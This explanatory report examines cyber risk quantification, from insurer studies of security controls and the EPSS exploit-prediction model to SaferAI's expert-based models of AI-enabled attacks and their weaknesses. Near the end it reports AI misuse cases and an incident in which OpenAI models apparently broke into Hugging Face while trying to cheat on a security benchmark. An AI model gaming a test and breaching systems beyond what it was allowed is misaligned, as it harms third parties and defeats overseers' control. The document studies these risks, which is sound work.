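The link between attacks and damage may be partly an artefact, because the same software measured both, and an organisation that monitors more of its machines will probably detect more of each. Damage months are also not the same as losses. Organisations with high attack pressure and high exposure averaged 9.6 damage months in one year, far more than the number of costly breaches any company is likely to have. Trend Micro also sells tools for reducing exposure. Matsukawa says the study does not establish causes.

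### The effect of a single control

A company deciding how to spend its security budget needs to know what each control does, which an overall rating doesn't show. In 2023, Marsh studied the effects of individual controls by matching customers' questionnaires with their insurance claims. The middle column of the table gives some of Marsh's results, as reported by Woods and Seymour. The last column shows what share of claims the control would have to prevent to account for the whole difference.

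| Control | Times less likely to make a claim | Claims the control would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down unneeded features) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Restricting administrator accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of staff devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Cybersecurity training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% |

Marsh compared companies one control at a time, so each figure also includes the effect of everything else that companies with that control tend to do. The figures cannot all be the effects of separate controls, because a company with all six would then be about 144 times less likely to make a claim than a company with none.

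The 5.58 figure for hardening is especially hard to take at face value. At-Bay reports that 52% of its cyber-related claims in 2025 began with an email and 14% with a supplier or customer. Even if hardening prevented all the remaining claims, the total would fall by only 34%, so companies without hardening would be about 1.5 times as likely to claim as hardened ones. Marsh's customers may face different attacks, and hardening can stop some malicious emails from doing damage. But much of the 5.58 probably arises because companies that harden their systems are better run in general.

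Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, comes last in the table. Yet a Microsoft study found that it cut the risk of account compromise by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's customers face more skilled attackers. Both findings could also be right, because if stolen passwords cause about 31% of claims, a control that prevents nearly all of those claims would still leave the other 69%.

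Confounding is easiest to see when a control could not plausibly have caused the result. Another study in the review, by Cyentia and the incident-response company Arete, found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step does not help a company restore its files. Woods and Seymour think companies that use multi-factor authentication are probably better prepared in other ways.

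Pain and Romanosky report that a 2025 Marsh study found organisations that regularly test their incident response plans significantly less likely to make a breach-related claim. Size alone would produce the opposite pattern, because large organisations are more likely to test their plans and also claim more often. But a response plan takes effect only after an attack has begun. A tested plan might contain some attacks before they become expensive enough for a claim, or it might simply be a sign of a careful company.

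Insurers often report how many victims had a security control but not how many of their customers overall had it, so readers can't judge whether the control helped. At-Bay found that 60% of the victims of Akira, a ransomware group behind more than 40% of the insurer's ransomware claims in 2025, had a leading tool for detecting attacks on devices. If 80% of all At-Bay's customers had such a tool, users were about 60% less likely than non-users to become victims, but if only 40% had one, users were more than twice as likely.

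At-Bay also says that the only Akira victims to avoid full encryption had experts monitoring their systems around the clock, and that no customer of its own monitoring service filed an Akira claim. The second result is good evidence for the service only if it has many customers. If each customer's risk of a claim were one in 1,000 and the service did nothing to reduce it, 500 customers would still have a 61% chance of no claims. At-Bay has a reason to publicise the result because it sells the service.

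Another At-Bay study, from 2023, found that 0.19% of customers running their own Microsoft email server made a claim in a year, compared with 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email. This is stronger evidence because it includes customers who did not claim. But companies that still run their own email servers may also have older systems elsewhere.

None of the 18 studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed was a randomised trial, which could separate the effect of a control from the effect of the kind of company that adopts it. They still consider the evidence for hardening and prompt updates fairly strong, because several studies agree and the technical reasons are clear. They would also expect commercial bias to favour products, whereas hardening and updating are mostly work that a company's own staff can do. Woods and Seymour have both worked for Coalition, an insurer whose claims data appears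 in the review.

The best predictors may also change, so a control that made little difference in old claims could matter a great deal now. Between its 2022 and 2024 studies, Gallagher Re found that weak mobile security had become more important and open network ports less so, as more people worked from home. Among At-Bay's customers, virtual private networks, which let staff connect from outside the office, were the way in for 38% of ransomware attacks with a known entry point in 2023 and 73% in 2025.

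### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Narrower forecasts are much easier to test. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores daily. CVSS scores, by contrast, do not estimate how likely an attack is.

EPSS is a machine-learning model that scores flaws using information such as their age, their vendor, mentions of them online and whether someone has published code that exploits them. Its developers compare the scores with attacks that security companies and other data providers detect over the following 30 days.

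Researchers test exploit prediction models for two properties. The first is calibration, which means that about 20% of the flaws given a 20% chance of exploitation are exploited. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found that the original version of EPSS was fairly well calibrated. The second property is whether the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A model that gave every flaw the average probability of exploitation would be well calibrated but useless for choosing which flaws to fix.

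Version 5, released in June 2026, ranks vulnerabilities clearly better than version 4. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633, up from 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. The company, which maintains EPSS, says it also improved calibration, but the announcement gives no figures for that.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares using the previous version of EPSS with fixing every flaw that has a CVSS score of 7 or more. Under the CVSS rule, a team would have to fix 50.7% of all published flaws. This would cover 74.6% of the flaws exploited in the next 30 days, but only about 6% of the flaws the team fixed would be among those exploited. With EPSS, the team could cover about the same share of exploited flaws by fixing only 6% of all published flaws, and 47% of the flaws it fixed would be among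 those exploited.

EPSS is testable because it makes many forecasts and their outcomes are known quickly. Version 5 scores more than 318,000 flaws, and when the developers released version 4, they were seeing attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month. If the model gives 1,000 flaws a 10% chance each, about 100 should be exploited within 30 days. If the true chance is 15%, the number will be about 150, and the error will be obvious as long as the flaws are reasonably independent. By contrast, testing the estimated theft rate for the customer database would take about 200 company-years of data.

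The same flaw exists at thousands of companies, so an attack on any of them counts as an outcome. To test a forecast of its own losses, a company has to wait until it is attacked and the costs are known. Frequent testing also shows when a model is getting worse. The developers noticed that version 3 had become slightly less accurate over two years and replaced it.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model's code, which limits what outsiders can check. But anyone can download the daily scores and compare them with their own records of attacks. Such independent checks matter because Empirical Security, which reported the results for version 5, also sells a more advanced model.

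EPSS predicts observed exploitation, so it cannot count attacks that nobody detects. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* acknowledges that "no observed activity" means only that the company's sensors did not detect any. The company has recorded exploitation of more than 18,000 flaws, or about one in 18 of those that version 5 scores. In its press release for version 5, however, it says that only about one in 40 is ever exploited (Empirical Security, 2026). The lower figure matches the score for random guessing, so it is probably the share exploited during the test period rather than the share ever exploited.

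EPSS predicts whether attackers will use a flaw somewhere, not whether they will use it against a particular company. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited flaws never appeared in attacks on more than one in 5,000 organisations. Even a correct forecast of 90% for such a flaw would therefore be of very little use in estimating one company's risk.

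EPSS scores do not account for a company's own defences or the damage an attack could do. To turn its score into an expected loss, the company with the customer database would still have to estimate how likely criminals are to target it, whether its other controls would stop them and what a theft would cost.

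## Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

People who assess the danger of AI models also have to translate test scores into expected losses. A test can show that a model can find and exploit software flaws, but someone still has to estimate how many criminals will use the model, how often they will attack, how often they will succeed and how much each successful attack will cost.

Criminals and spies already use AI in attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that the AI developer Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Neither case shows how much harm to expect from such attacks in a year.

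### What capability thresholds leave out

AI developers mostly manage this danger with capability thresholds. Their safety frameworks describe dangerous abilities, and the developer adds safeguards if tests show that a model has one. Jackson and her co-authors compared the thresholds of several companies, mostly as they stood in 2025. OpenAI's "high" threshold covers a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Anthropic's covers one that can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift", where uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, volume or damage from using AI.

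Words such as "significantly" and "sufficient" have no fixed meaning, so a developer can interpret them more loosely when a threshold becomes inconvenient. Jackson and colleagues also object that many frameworks compare a new model with the AI tools already available. If each new model made attacks 20% more damaging than the last, five models would multiply the damage by about 2.5, even though no single increase looked alarming.

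A few thresholds include numbers. The AI company Magic sets one at a tenfold fall in the cost of discovering new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubled attacker productivity but later removed it. These numbers measure attackers' costs and speed, not victims' losses. A tenfold fall in the cost of an attack could bring ten times as many attacks or hardly any more, depending on whether cost was what limited attackers.

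SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, wants estimates of the harm AI could cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out its approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They want to be able to say, for example, that if an AI model scores above a certain level, they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. They point to aviation, where US rules require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

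They also argue that a numerical estimate is easier to prove wrong than a verbal one. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the annual figures do not change, reviewers know that something needs correcting. This is a fair point about a tenfold rise, but a 50% rise would be much harder to detect in loss records that differ as widely as those of Verizon, Cyentia and IBM.

### One benchmark and one step of an attack

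SaferAI began with a small pilot in March 2025. Murray and colleagues imagined a criminal gang that tricks staff at a large US company with targeted emails, installs malware and steals data or money. They asked security experts to estimate the chance of success at only one step, creating and installing the malware with help from AI. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

The experts based their answers on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles and, for each, asked the experts to estimate the gang's chance of success if that was the hardest puzzle its AI could solve. The experts spent seven and a half minutes on a first answer, five minutes discussing it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes revising it.

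Of the twenty experts invited, five completed the exercise and understood the question as intended. Their final answers were:

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

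Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited skills, so an AI that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a puzzle, with many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

Before any discussion, the five experts' answers for the easiest puzzle were all between 25% and 35%. The groups' answers diverged as the puzzles got harder. The experts may have really disagreed about the harder puzzles, or several rounds of discussion may have drawn each group towards its own consensus, but five people are too few to tell which. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their answer each time.

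Because the factors are multiplied together, the disagreement would change the estimate of annual harm proportionally. Compared with the 25% baseline, Group B's answer for the hardest puzzle would raise expected harm by about half, while Group A's would nearly triple it. Murray and his co-authors concluded that building more puzzles would not resolve the disagreement. They recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

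### From one step to a whole attack

By December 2025, SaferAI had extended the method to nine kinds of attack, which it describes in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model uses the same formula:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

This structure is close to the FAIR tree. The first two factors together give threat event frequency, the third is vulnerability and the fourth is loss magnitude. But SaferAI's figure covers all victims of one kind of attack, whereas a FAIR analysis usually covers one organisation. Separating attackers from attempts also distinguishes two possible effects of AI, bringing in new criminals and letting existing ones work faster.

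To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, SaferAI divides it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Its 14 "tactics" are goals such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the attack fail, and leaves out tactics that another step already covers. The attacker must succeed at every remaining tactic, so the probability of success for the whole attack is the product of the probabilities for each tactic.

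If a tactic can be achieved in two ways and the attacker can try both, the researchers first combine their chances of success. For example, independent chances of 40% and 50% combine to 0.4 + 0.5 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 70%.

### Ransomware without AI

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on businesses with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who get their ransomware from a criminal developer in return for a share of the proceeds. They break in through a flaw in an internet-facing application, copy the company's data and encrypt its files. They then demand payment both to unlock the files and to keep the data private, which is called double extortion.

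SaferAI first estimated the annual harm without AI. No one has a list of such gangs, so it started by assuming that eight ransomware suppliers had 700 affiliates and that 200 of these were ten-person gangs. It then assumed that 40% of the gangs attack businesses of this size, that 40% of those use double extortion, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which SaferAI rounded to ten, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

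The estimated harm depends heavily on the assumed rate of double extortion. SaferAI took its 40% from a source that found more than one form of extortion in 40.9% of attacks, but other sources it cites found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Some of those cases involve no encryption and would not count as double extortion. Still, a rate of 90% would give about 21 gangs and double the estimated harm.

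The researchers estimated the number of attacks a gang attempts each year in three ways. The gang's working hours allow about 150. Dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of 10% gives 350. A gang that wants one paid ransom a month would need 400. The researchers chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The figure of 350 depends on what counts as an affiliate. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had about three victims per affiliate per year. SaferAI treated each affiliate in such figures as one person, so a ten-person gang would have about 35 successes a year. Elsewhere in the model, SaferAI treated a whole gang as one affiliate, which would mean only a handful of successes a year. The final model gives each gang about 13 successes a year, so it could be wrong by a factor of roughly three in either direction.

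An attack has nine steps at which it can fail. The attackers have to get in, run their code, gain administrator rights, find the valuable systems, spread to them, gather the data, keep control of their malware, send the data out and encrypt the files. Multiplying SaferAI's most likely values in that order gives the chance of success:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

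Most of these values are judgements informed by surveys of small firms' defences, and a security expert then reviewed the judgements. If each value were 10% too high, the product would be about 2.4 times the correct figure.

SaferAI assumes that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, bringing the damage to about $0.8 million. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, the expected harm is about $102 million a year.

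The researchers compared the ransom portion of the modelled harm with an outside figure. Ransoms account for about $20 million of the annual harm from these gangs, which have 100 members in total. At the same rate, an assumed 3,000 affiliates would take in $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The two totals are reassuringly close, although ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled harm and the 3,000 is itself an estimate.

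### Adding AI to the model

SaferAI estimated the effect of AI using benchmark results as key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that give indirect evidence about a risk factor. It considered more than twenty security benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model for grading. It kept Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests whether AI can find, exploit or fix real flaws that companies have paid people to report.

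Each factor in the ransomware model depends on one of two benchmarks. BountyBench informs the estimates for the chances of getting in, running code and gaining administrator rights, and for the number of gangs and attempts. Cybench informs the rest, including the size of the ransom, although SaferAI concedes that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

As in the pilot, experts consider the hardest task that an AI can solve and assume that it can also solve all the easier ones. Real AI systems don't always follow this pattern. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of came from an OpenAI agent that found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. They then treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would exceed 113.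 This method credits the agent with twelve tasks that it did not solve and leaves out three harder ones that it did.

Nine security experts then estimated the factors for this small-business scenario over two rounds of the IDEA protocol, each giving 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different security experts. It also ran the simulated experts on the small-business scenario and published the simulated estimates, though the human experts expected much larger increases in harm.

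The table compares the most likely values without AI to the simulated experts' values for the best AI available in October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that has mastered both benchmarks. SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences stay the same.

| Factor | Without AI | October 2025 AI | Both benchmarks mastered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
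| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Other four steps combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| **Chance that an attack succeeds** | **6.4%** | **10.4%** | **13.2%** |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
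| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| **Expected annual harm** | **$104 million** | **$246 million** | **$555 million** |

The bottom row comes from multiplying the most likely values, as SaferAI did to get its $102 million, but with less rounding. The combined figure for the other four steps stays the same because SaferAI did not ask for new estimates of steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

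By this calculation, the AI of October 2025 multiplies harm by about 2.4, and an AI that has mastered both benchmarks multiplies it by about 5.3. The largest change in any single estimate at the October 2025 level is in the chance of running code, which rises by less than a quarter. Harm more than doubles because many small increases multiply together.

The October 2025 column is out of date. SaferAI notes that one of OpenAI's leading models solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and its estimates for October 2025 use a score of 55%. The best models are probably well past that now.

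### Combining the experts' estimates

SaferAI builds each model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. In these models, the risk factors depend on the benchmark score. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the attacker has succeeded at the step before. These estimates are enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but the network can't be used to answer every question about how the steps are related.

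In each round of the Monte Carlo simulation that follows, the software picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This preserves any general optimism or pessimism the expert has. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four main factors and another thinks it changes nothing. About half of the rounds will have a sixteenfold increase in harm and the rest will have no increase, so harm is multiplied by about 8.5 on average. If the software chose an expert separately for each factor, the average would be about 5.1, and only about one round in 16 would have the sixteenfold increase.

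The simulated experts' 90% range for average annual harm from small-business ransomware is $8.8 million to $1.75 billion with October 2025 AI, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with AI that has mastered both benchmarks. These ranges show how unsure the experts are about the average year, not how much individual years vary, as the spread for the stolen customer database does. Harm in a single year could therefore fall outside them.

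The distribution for October 2025 AI peaks at $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million without AI. These are different statistics, so their similarity does not mean that AI makes no difference. The $102 million is a product of most likely values. In a simulation, a low draw for any one of the nine steps reduces the chance of success, so the most common result is much lower than the product. For October 2025 AI, the most common chance of success in the simulation is 1.6%, compared with about 10% from multiplying the most likely values. The increase from $104 million to $246 million in the table compares two values of the same statistic.

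### Results for the nine scenarios

SaferAI compares the scenarios by their average simulated harm. The attackers range from amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top cyber unit of a leading state.

| Attackers | Attack | Expected harm with October 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Diverting invoice payments through phishing | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with purchased passwords | Higher |
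| One to three criminals | Stealing login details to sell | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Overwhelming banks and other firms with traffic | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against small businesses | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| State-level group | Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | Higher |
| State-level group | Sabotage of a major electricity supplier | Higher |
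| Leading state's top unit | Stealing designs from a defence contractor | Lower |

Harm rises in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase for amateur phishing. An AI that had mastered both benchmarks would raise harm further. But SaferAI selected scenarios partly because it expected AI to help the attackers, so the proportion in which harm rises is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

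There is reason to doubt the two falls. The simulated experts suggested that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but attackers can stop using a tool that hinders them. As a second explanation, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even if the most likely value stays the same. For example, a PERT curve with a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 40 has a mean of 13.5. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 20 lowers the mean to 10.8.

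No single factor drives the increase across the nine scenarios. SaferAI measures each factor's contribution by the logarithm of its growth, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. Applied to the most likely values for small-business ransomware, this method attributes 57% of the increase with October 2025 AI to a higher chance of success, 21% to more gangs, 13% to greater damage and 8% to more attempts. If AI mastered both benchmarks, the share from extra gangs would rise to 34%. The number of attempts is not the largest factor in any scenario, partly because the simulated experts' estimates assumed that more frequent attacks would attract the police.

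SaferAI also looked for signs that AI would let attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For electricity suppliers, the number of groups attacking large targets grew more than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks on large targets grew less than those on small ones.

The researchers warn against basing decisions on the exact figures yet. They present the results as illustrations rather than forecasts, and suggest using them to compare risks and set priorities. The models can help a defender see which steps of an attack to study first, but comparisons between scenarios need care because they may reflect how the simulated experts set their ranges as much as what AI can do.

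### Setting thresholds with Bayesian networks

SaferAI estimates how much harm to expect, but someone still has to decide how much is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to track how close AI is to an intolerable level of risk. Their example is a threshold that AI would cross if it changed attackers' methods so much that defences could not keep up.

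The network estimates the probability that AI has crossed the threshold by combining variables that analysts can monitor. For phishing, these include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well AI selects and researches its targets, how much of a campaign it can automate, and how many attacks occur. Each variable has several possible states, and each state has a probability.

The network can update this probability as evidence arrives. In one experiment that the paper cites, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails from a fully automated AI system. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing emails achieved 12%. Suppose analysts had put the chance that AI phishing had outpaced defences at 20%. They think a result like this would be 80% likely if it had and 30% likely if it had not. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

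(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

If experts thought the result was 60% likely even when defences were keeping up, the new probability would be only 25%. Experts still have to judge what the experiment's click rate implies.

Phishing counts are even harder to interpret. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted about 275,000 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The number roughly quadrupled, but the counts do not show how much of the growth came from AI.

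Jackson and her co-authors prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. The two can be combined, though, as in SaferAI's models, which run Monte Carlo simulations on a Bayesian network using expert estimates. The stronger argument for a network is that it makes assumptions visible. A critic can propose a different link or probability, which is impossible with a phrase such as "sufficient uplift".

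Under the proposal, researchers could test a network by checking that it matches the known stages of attacks, asking specialists whether anything important is missing, and comparing its results with those of simulated attacks. The most demanding test is to give the network only earlier data and see whether it predicts the two AI-assisted campaigns of 2025. Two events are far too few to show that its probabilities are accurate, but a network that gave both a probability near zero would need changing.

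Jackson and her co-authors do not propose a specific probability at which a developer should stop. They think society should decide what level is intolerable, and that statistics cannot answer that question. Most of the people who would suffer from AI-assisted attacks do not decide whether to release a model, and public opinion may take a long time to influence those who do.

### Other harms and use in practice

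SaferAI also intends its method to cover biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. These areas have even fewer records than cybercrime, although the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on estimates of how often they happen. The method excludes harms that build up through long chains of effects, such as disruption to jobs.

Other researchers have tried to quantify biological risk. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that starts from a hypothetical test result in which AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Righetti and Halstead estimate how much more likely that would make an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. As in SaferAI's cyber models, the hard part is inferring from a test score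 what someone would do with the ability.

The methodology paper also describes another way to measure how much AI helps cyber attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI and identified the steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. This reduction is easier to test than the chance of success, because researchers can time people or AI systems at a task, but it doesn't establish how many more attacks would occur if attacks took fewer resources.

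Regulation is creating some demand for such models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for systematic risk modelling, and Jackson and her co-authors say that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk. No developer or regulator appears to have published a decision based on SaferAI's estimates.

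## Which criticisms carry over to AI risk models

SaferAI's models multiply frequency, probability and damage, as FAIR does, so most of the objections to FAIR apply to them too. Unlike FAIR, they also need an estimate of how much attackers gain from an AI that reaches a given benchmark score.

### No record links scores to attacks

Bejtlich's complaint about FAIR's inputs applies even more strongly to SaferAI's estimates of uplift. A FAIR analyst can sometimes replace an opinion with a count, such as the number of laptops lost last year. SaferAI could do the same for parts of its non-AI baseline, using surveys and ransom figures. But every estimate of uplift is a judgement, because no verifiable data connect benchmark scores to attackers' success, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges.

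SaferAI replies that experiments can't supply all the missing data. Researchers can't recruit a leading state's hacking unit to test it with and without AI, and they can't test an AI that doesn't exist yet. This is a good reason to ask experts, but it doesn't make their answers accurate.

The benchmarks are also a poor match for some attacks. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker), but the scenario with the largest relative increase in harm was amateur phishing. The estimates for that scenario depend on using an AI's performance on hacking tasks to guess how well it would deceive someone who pays invoices.

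SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part, for one scenario only. The other 34 might have given higher or lower estimates. Each expert supplies about a ninth of the simulated results, so individual mistakes matter too. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

SaferAI also checked whether its experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The mean correlation was 0.38. Individual results ran from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, for an expert who usually gave wider ranges when further from the average.

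This scoring compares the experts with one another, not with the truth, so it doesn't test their calibration. Suppose the group thinks an AI would raise an attacker's chance of success to 60%, but the true figure is 80%. An expert who says 55% to 65% gains points for being close to the group and giving a narrow range, even though the range misses the true figure. An expert who says 75% to 85% is right but loses points for disagreeing confidently. SaferAI accepts that all its experts could be far from the true value, as the experts were at Baltic Cyber Shield.

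Cooke's method would test the experts on questions with known answers. Uplift experiments could provide some of these questions if the experts predicted the results before publication.

### Simulated experts

Collecting human estimates for a single scenario took weeks or months, so SaferAI relied on its five simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. One human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

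Both groups estimated small-business ransomware. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Total uplift could differ by more than a factor of ten, because moderate differences multiply. If the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage are each 54% lower, their product is about a tenth as large.

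A few very high results also pulled the human average above the range covering the middle half of the human results. The typical human result was therefore closer to the simulated ones than that average was.

SaferAI concludes that its estimates for the other scenarios may be too low. This assumes the human experts were right, but their estimates may have been too high. Close agreement on probabilities shows that a language model can produce answers like an expert's, which can save time, but it doesn't show whether either answer is accurate.

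Five personas run on one language model are also unlikely to give five independent opinions. Their estimates varied less than the human experts' did, and SaferAI suspects the personas were too similar. A second round of estimates didn't noticeably improve the results, although human panels usually benefit from one.

The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate of uplift for a harder task. This was inconsistent, because they had been told that the AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They may have responded to how relevant each task looked. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising estimates.

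### How narrower ranges can hide uplift

Harm appears to fall in two cases, ransomware against large companies and espionage, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. These ranges left out the high values that had raised the baseline's mean.

The falls can become large when several factors are multiplied. In the earlier example, narrowing one factor's range cut its mean by 20%. If the same happened to all four main factors, expected harm would fall by 59%, even though each factor's most likely value stayed the same.

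Narrowing the ranges can even make the model show a fall in harm when harm should rise. Suppose AI raises every value in all four ranges by 20%. Harm should roughly double, because 1.2⁴ is 2.07. But if the ranges also narrow as above, each mean ends up about 4% below its baseline, and the modelled harm falls by 14%.

In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell. The same problem lowered individual factors in three scenarios where total harm rose, two involving small criminal groups and one involving denial-of-service attacks. The uplift estimates for those three may therefore also be too low, and differences in uplift between scenarios partly reflect how skewed their baselines were. SaferAI could avoid this by asking how many times larger AI would make each factor, then multiplying the whole baseline distribution by the answer.

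### Damage, defenders and new attacks

The damage from a successful attack probably has a heavy tail, as recorded breach losses do. SaferAI asks experts for a best guess and a plausible range, and relies on them to account for rare disasters. It acknowledges that this is hard to do intuitively and that modelling the extremes separately would probably be more accurate. Officials may also care more about the chance of harm above some limit than about the average harm.

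The human experts' distribution of total harm became more heavy-tailed as the AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen the effects of the strongest AI. The simulated experts showed no such pattern, so the models may give too little weight to disasters in the eight scenarios without human estimates.

SaferAI's models leave out defenders' response to AI because SaferAI expects attackers to adopt it faster. Even a modest response could change the result, because small improvements multiply across the steps of an attack for defenders as they do for attackers. In the small-business scenario, defences that cut the chance of success at each of the nine steps by about 9% would cancel the increase in harm from the AI of October 2025.

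If AI made ransomware more profitable, more gangs might take it up, and companies losing more money might spend more on security. A model that estimates the number of gangs separately from their profits can miss both effects. SaferAI could model these connections, but experts would have to estimate how strong they are.

Entirely new attacks are even harder to model. If nobody carries out an attack today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. SaferAI's example is an amateur attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. A modeler would have to guess the number of future attackers without a past number to start from.

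Some AI-related incidents already fall outside the nine scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe North Koreans with minimal coding ability who used AI to hold engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies. In July 2026, OpenAI reported an intrusion with no human attacker. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they used at least three previously unknown flaws. A formula that starts with the number of criminals or spies would not have included this event.

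Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that such models were capable of the attack. Benchmarks can therefore help people anticipate what an AI can do, even when a risk model leaves out the circumstances in which the AI does it.

### Access to the best models

SaferAI assumes that attackers can use the best AI without restrictions. But developers of closed models, which run on their developers' computers, can refuse requests and ban users. Attackers can avoid these controls by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but those models are less capable.

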